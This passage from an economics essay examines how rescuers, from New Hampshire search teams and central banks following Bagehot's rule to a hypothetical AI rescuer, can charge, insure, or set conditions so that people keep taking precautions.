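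### What a rescue should cost the person rescued

In the earlier care model, a rescuer spends 50 to remove 90 of a loss of 100. Someone who gets this help for free lets the chance of disaster rise to 10 per cent. If he has to pay for the rescue, he counts the charge as part of his loss and takes more care.

| Charge for a rescue | Spending on care | Chance of disaster | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
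| 0 | 0.69 | 10% | 6.69 |
| 25 | 1.95 | 2.9% | 3.66 |
| 50 | 2.48 | 1.7% | 3.48 |
| 90 | 3.00 | 1% | 3.60 |

The total cost of care, residual loss and rescue is lowest when the charge equals the cost of the rescue. A charge of 90 would make the person as careful as if he had no rescuer, but the extra care would cost more than it saved. It makes sense to take somewhat more risk when a good rescuer is available. The charge does not have to be exact, since one that covers half the cost of the rescue brings more than nine tenths of the improvement.

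If a rescue costs 5, charging 5 lowers the total only from 2.19 to 2.10, so people who exploit a rescuer whose costs are this low do little harm unless they also endanger someone else. In the earlier example with a bystander who lost 30 in each disaster, charging 35 to cover both the rescue and the bystander's loss lowers the total from 5.19 to 3.20. If an AI can rescue people for almost nothing, the main reason to charge them would be the harm they do to others.

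### Bills for negligent hikers

New Hampshire's *Search and Rescue Response Expenses; Recovery*, a law in force since 2008, requires people to pay the reasonable cost of a rescue by the state's Fish and Game Department if their negligence made it necessary. Someone who does not pay can lose their driving licence.

In August 2026 the department said it would bill four 18-year-olds after volunteers found them on a cold, windy ridge at 1:15 a.m. The teenagers had set out at 3:30 p.m. on a seven-to-nine-hour hike without headlamps or enough food and water, according to CBS News' *New Hampshire to bill "unprepared" teen hikers for high-altitude rescue*.

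Charging only the negligent protects careful people from paying for bad luck. Suppose the law in the care model requires people to spend 2.48 on care and charges 50 for a rescue only if they spend less. People will meet the standard because their total expected cost is 2.65 if they do and at least about 3.48 if they don't.

But someone then has to decide who was negligent, and few cases leave as clear a record as Edward Bacon's. He dislocated his artificial hip on a hike, and New Hampshire's Supreme Court upheld the bill for his rescue. According to the state's Department of Justice, the facts the court noted included five earlier dislocations, training in a city park, a forecast of high winds and heavy rain, and his decision to jump over a rock ledge.

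The Appalachian Mountain Club's *Who Pays for Search and Rescue?* reports that over five years the department billed 85 of the 160 negligent people it rescued, and that a third of bills go unpaid. So only about one in three negligent hikers paid.

Hikers can also avoid the charge for ordinary negligence by buying a Hike Safe card, which costs $25 a year according to the New Hampshire Fish and Game Department's *Hiking Safety*. Cardholders are still liable if they were reckless or grossly negligent, according to New Jersey 101.5's *Four NJ teens rescued from Franconia Ridge after night hike gone wrong*. The card raises money for rescues, but it weakens the incentive to be careful that the charge was meant to create, because careful and careless hikers pay the same price.

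These figures do not show whether the law has made hikers more careful. The Appalachian Mountain Club says rescues have kept increasing, but so has the number of hikers.

### The danger that people will call too late

Rescue organisations have long objected that people who fear a bill will wait too long to call. In National Parks Traveler (2009), several of them, the US Coast Guard and the National Park Service said they opposed billing or did not bill. The Colorado Search and Rescue Association keeps a list of people who avoided calling because of the cost. *Do Adventurers Have To Pay For Backcountry Rescues?* (Housman, 2025) describes some of these people, including a climber with a broken pelvis who tried to climb to safety. Rocky Mountain Rescue Group's *No Charge for Rescue* says the group's teams have seen such fears delay and complicate rescues.

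A list of cases cannot show how often this happens, and the organisations that collect the cases are campaigning against charges. There are better figures for heart attacks, where patients also have to decide whether to seek help they may be unable to afford. CardioExchange's *The Acute Dangers of Insufficient Health Insurance* (2010) describes a study of 3,721 patients at 24 American hospitals. In the study, 48.6 per cent of uninsured patients took more than six hours to reach hospital, compared with 44.6 per cent of insured patients who worried about the cost of care and 39.3 per cent of insured patients who did not.

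However, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Insurance and prehospital delay in patients ≤55 years with acute myocardial infarction*, found no link between insurance and delays of more than 12 hours. Both findings could be right if cost makes people hesitate for a few hours but rarely for half a day. Uninsured patients may also delay for other reasons.

The way a rescuer charges could reduce this danger. Suppose a tired hiker can call at dusk for a guide to walk him out, at a cost of 5. If he carries on, he has a 30 per cent chance of collapsing and needing a rescue that costs him 50, with a further loss of 10, so carrying on costs him 18 on average. He calls early if he knows that an early call costs 5, but keeps walking if he thinks that every call costs 50.

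A rescuer could therefore publish its prices in advance and charge less for early calls. It would need to keep the charge well below what the rescue is worth to the caller, and wait until he is safe to ask about money. An AI that noticed trouble by itself would not have to wait for a call, but it would have to watch people closely.

### Deductibles and compulsory insurance

A deductible is the part of a loss that an insured person pays before the insurer pays anything. A disaster relief agency could use one by leaving households to pay the first £5,000 of repairs. In the care model, making the person pay another 10 of each loss cuts the chance of disaster from 10 to 5 per cent and the total cost from 6.69 to 4.39.

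Deductibles cost careful and careless people the same amount, and poor people find them hardest to pay. They suit property damage better than medical emergencies, because even insured patients in the heart attack study took longer to reach hospital if they worried about money.

Charges and deductibles also fail when a disaster costs more than the person responsible owns. Insurance avoids this by collecting money beforehand. If everyone has to buy it and the price depends on their precautions, careless people pay more even if they never have an accident. In the care model, insurance that covers the rescuer's costs would have a fair price of 5 for someone who spends 0.69 on care and 0.83 for someone who spends 2.48. Spending 1.79 more on care would therefore save 4.17 on insurance.

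The best evidence comes from *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011), which studied underground fuel tanks at American petrol stations over 14 years. Federal rules required owners to show that they could pay for leaks. Michigan and neighbouring states set up funds to cover the cost, and these funds charged owners of rusting steel tanks no more than owners of new ones. Michigan's fund ran out of money and closed in 1995, so owners there had to buy private insurance, which was cheaper for safer tanks.

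The share of Michigan's tanks that leaked then fell by more than 20 per cent compared with states that kept their funds. Yin and colleagues estimate that this prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs. They attribute the fall to insurers rewarding owners who closed or replaced tanks before a leak. Almost everyone used a state fund where one existed, so the fall was not a result of careful owners choosing private insurance.

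Michigan also changed its cleanup rules around this time, which may have had some effect. Owners may have reported fewer leaks once the state stopped paying for them, though the penalty for hiding one was $11,000 a day.

Michigan's Underground Storage Tank System Cleanup Advisory Board (2013) concluded that private insurance was not the best way to provide predictable, reliable protection from leaks, and recommended a new state programme. Six of the board's nine members came from fuel companies or their trade associations, which stood to gain from public money. But their complaint could still be valid, because an insurer that prices risk well may also look for reasons not to pay.

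### Bagehot's rule

Central banks can also charge for their help. Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, argued in *Lombard Street* (1873) that in a panic the Bank of England should lend as much as people asked for, but only at a very high interest rate and only against good security. The high rate would discourage anyone who did not need the money, and the security requirement would exclude banks that had already lost their money on bad loans.

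Suppose a sound bank holds £10 million of safe bonds that nobody will buy during a panic. If the Bank of England lends it £10 million for a month at 10 per cent a year instead of the usual 3 per cent, the bank pays about £58,000 in extra interest. It would much rather pay this than fail, but it would have been better off keeping more cash. The central bank can also lend without asking whether the borrower deserves help, because it only has to judge the security.

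Thomson Hankey, a former governor of the Bank of England, feared that such a policy would encourage recklessness. Bignon, Flandreau and Ugolini (2012), in *Bagehot for Beginners*, found little sign of this in the Bank's archives. Its emergency lending became much more generous after 1847, but fewer of the debts it accepted turned out to be bad. Bignon and colleagues think the Bank became stricter about security as it lent more freely. This shows that the Bank protected itself, though banks may have taken more risk with assets they never brought to it.

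Bagehot's rule is harder to follow when nobody knows what a bank's assets are worth. *Towards a microeconomic theory of the finance-driven business cycle* (2013) points out that in a panic, a central bank may struggle to tell a solvent bank that has run short of cash from an insolvent one.

A high price can deter banks that need help, just as it can deter hikers. Banks may also avoid emergency loans because borrowing suggests to others that they are in trouble. *Bailout Stigma* (2020) uses a model to show that this stigma can justify more generous terms than Bagehot recommended. *The Federal Reserve's Response to the Global Financial Crisis* (2023) reports that the Federal Reserve did not charge high rates on its emergency loans during the 2008 financial crisis, and that the economists Mishkin and White considered this a violation of Bagehot's rule. Charging high rates is therefore another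 policy that a rescuer may announce in calm times and abandon in a crisis.

### Rescuing depositors but not owners

When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the authorities protected its depositors but not its shareholders. Depositors kept the money they needed for wages and rent, while the owners bore the losses from the risks they had taken.

However, making the owners lose everything may not be enough to stop the bets. In the earlier bank example, the owners still preferred risky loans because lenders who expected a rescue charged nothing extra for risk.

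Suppose instead that £50 million of the £90 million that bank borrowed comes from ordinary depositors. The government protects them, and the bank must repay them first. The other £40 million comes from professional investors, whom the government doesn't protect. If the risky loans fail, the remaining £50 million goes to the depositors and the investors get nothing. Since this happens one time in five, the investors demand £50 million when the loans succeed. That leaves the owners with £15 million four times in five, or £12 million on average. The cautious loans would bring them £14 million, so they choose those.

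This works only if the investors can see what the bank is doing and believe that the government will let them lose money. After Lehman's failure, many seem to have doubted that it would.

### Help that depends on earlier precautions

Bagehot's demand for good security rewards banks that took care before the panic. Other rescuers could also reward care without leaving anyone in danger. For example, firefighters could defend every house, while the government helped people rebuild only if they had fitted a fire-resistant roof. People are more likely to believe this threat because refusing someone money to rebuild, though unpleasant, is much easier than leaving him in a burning house.

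There is little direct evidence on how well such conditions work. American households must buy flood insurance after receiving federal aid, but this rule is a weak test of such conditions because it applies to the next flood and does not penalise anyone for being uninsured in the last one.

Conditions on help also favour precautions that are easy to check. A hiker can show a ranger his headlamp, but not his willingness to turn back in bad weather. Some people will fail to meet a condition because they cannot afford to, so the rescuer might do more good by paying for the precaution.

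### Limits on risk before anything goes wrong

Governments can also restrict risk-taking directly, with speed limits, closed trails or bans on building beside rivers. These limits can work even on people who cannot pay, because they do not require anyone to refuse help or to collect money after a disaster. In the care model, requiring everyone to spend 2.48 on care would lower the total cost to 3.48, as a charge of 50 does.

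The regulator would have to know the right amount, though, and it differs between people. An expert climber may be safe on a route that would kill a beginner. A charge lets each climber decide using what he knows about his own skill, while a closed trail keeps both out.

One such limit requires a bank's owners to put in a minimum amount of their own money. In the example where lenders are certain of a rescue, the owners would prefer the cautious loans only if they had to provide more than £40 million of the £100 million themselves. Duchin and Sosyura's evidence suggests that banks can get around such rules by making riskier loans.

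Limits also need someone to enforce them. At five trailheads in New Hampshire's White Mountains, rangers and volunteers look out for hikers with poor footwear or too little water, but according to the Appalachian Mountain Club, the volunteers cannot stop anyone from going on. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) found that small firms could ignore rules for managing their fuel tanks and escape later fines by going bankrupt.

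A powerful AI could enforce limits far more thoroughly. It could check every hiker's rucksack, keep every car below the speed limit and inspect every laboratory without stopping. But to catch the few reckless people, it would have to watch everyone, even where people now expect privacy. Whoever controlled the AI could use the same system to find political opponents or stop a protest. Such enforcement would also stop people from taking risks they had chosen, and being able to take those risks is part of the benefit of having a rescuer.

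Such limits are therefore easiest to justify when the danger falls on others and nobody could pay for the harm afterwards. An escaped pathogen could kill millions, and no fine or insurance policy would make up for that. This is a strong reason to inspect the few laboratories that handle such pathogens, but not to monitor every skier.

### People, firms and states

A modest charge for a rescue made necessary by negligence is probably enough to keep most individuals careful, especially as their own safety is also at stake. The charge should depend on income, because a $2,500 bill means little to a rich hiker and could ruin a poor one. A tax on dangerous activities, which Anderson would allow, avoids large bills, but it encourages people to go less often and does not reward them for taking more care when they go.

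Firms are easier to charge, but they can do more damage than they can pay for. Compulsory insurance, or having owners put a large amount of their own money at risk, deals with this better than a fine. If the firm in the earlier software example also had to cover its customers' losses, its yearly cost with the AI would be £1.4 million if it kept its security staff and £2.0 million if it didn't, so it would keep them.

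States are the hardest to charge. A poor country may have no money left after a hurricane, and nobody can force a nuclear power to pay. Any charge would also fall on citizens who may have had no say in their government's decision. Donors could help a poor country buy disaster insurance and let its government keep any discount it earned by building shelters. The best remedy for a powerful aggressor may be to stop it from profiting. If an AI halted a war and other states refused to recognise any captured territory, the aggressor would gain less from starting it.

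### What an AI could do by itself

An AI rescuer could do some of this without legal power. It could warn people before they set out, as the White Mountains volunteers do, and tell them clearly what it could not save them from. The Mountain Rescue Association's *What is MRA's position on charging for search and rescue?* likewise favors education and training over charges. However, a warning does not help if people already understand the danger and expect a rescue.

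The AI could also report near misses. If it prevented a crash without telling the driver, he might never learn how close he had come, and would go on driving the same way. Telling him would correct that, and publishing anonymous totals would show insurers and governments where people were becoming careless. But a long list of successful rescues could make people trust the AI too much, so it would have to publish its failures as well.

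The rescuer could save lives without protecting the gains people took risks to get. For example, it could stop a bank's collapse from shutting down the payment system without restoring the bank's losing investments, or bring a climber down without helping him reach the summit. When it could not protect everyone, it could protect bystanders first. *Reduction of systemic risk by means of Pigouvian taxation* (2014) simulates a rescue fund that works like this. The fund lets the first bank fail and then rescues the banks that had lent to it, so no bank can count on being saved from its own risks. But the lenders are only partly bystanders, and protecting them gives them less reason to check whom they lend to.

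Fines, compulsory insurance, limits on what people may do, and taking a failed bank from its shareholders all require law. An AI that imposed penalties on its own would act as both police and judge, and the person it punished might have nowhere to appeal. Law may also be needed to stop rival companies from competing to offer help without conditions.

### Keeping precautions alive

None of these remedies ensures that people could cope if the rescuer failed. When a rescue is cheap, charging people what it costs gives them little reason to take care, and an AI that always works gives them no practice at coping without it.

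It may be enough for people to be able to resume precautions when they need to. Suppose an AI fails one year in a hundred, and in that year people who have forgotten how to protect themselves have a 20 per cent chance of losing 100. If regular drills cut that chance to 5 per cent, they save an average of 0.15 per person a year, so they are worthwhile if they cost less than that. Full precautions, by comparison, cost 3.00 a year. The AI could help by switching itself off at announced times, but only for tasks where a mistake would do little harm.

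Drills help little when a failure leaves no time to react, as when a levee breaks at night. Some precautions have to be in place beforehand, such as sealed laboratories, vaccine stocks and a way for rival governments to talk in a crisis. Individuals and firms have too little reason to pay for these, so governments would have to require or fund them.

The rescuer also needs larger reserves as everyone else gives up their own. Bagehot warned of this in London, where other banks depended on the Bank of England's reserve in a panic. According to *Lombard Street*, the Bank had £5.8 million in reserve when a panic began in 1866 and lent £13 million within a few days. It ran out of money, and the government had to help. An AI rescuer would need a backup too. A second AI running similar software might fail in the same way, so the backup should include trained human crews whose equipment works without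 either system.
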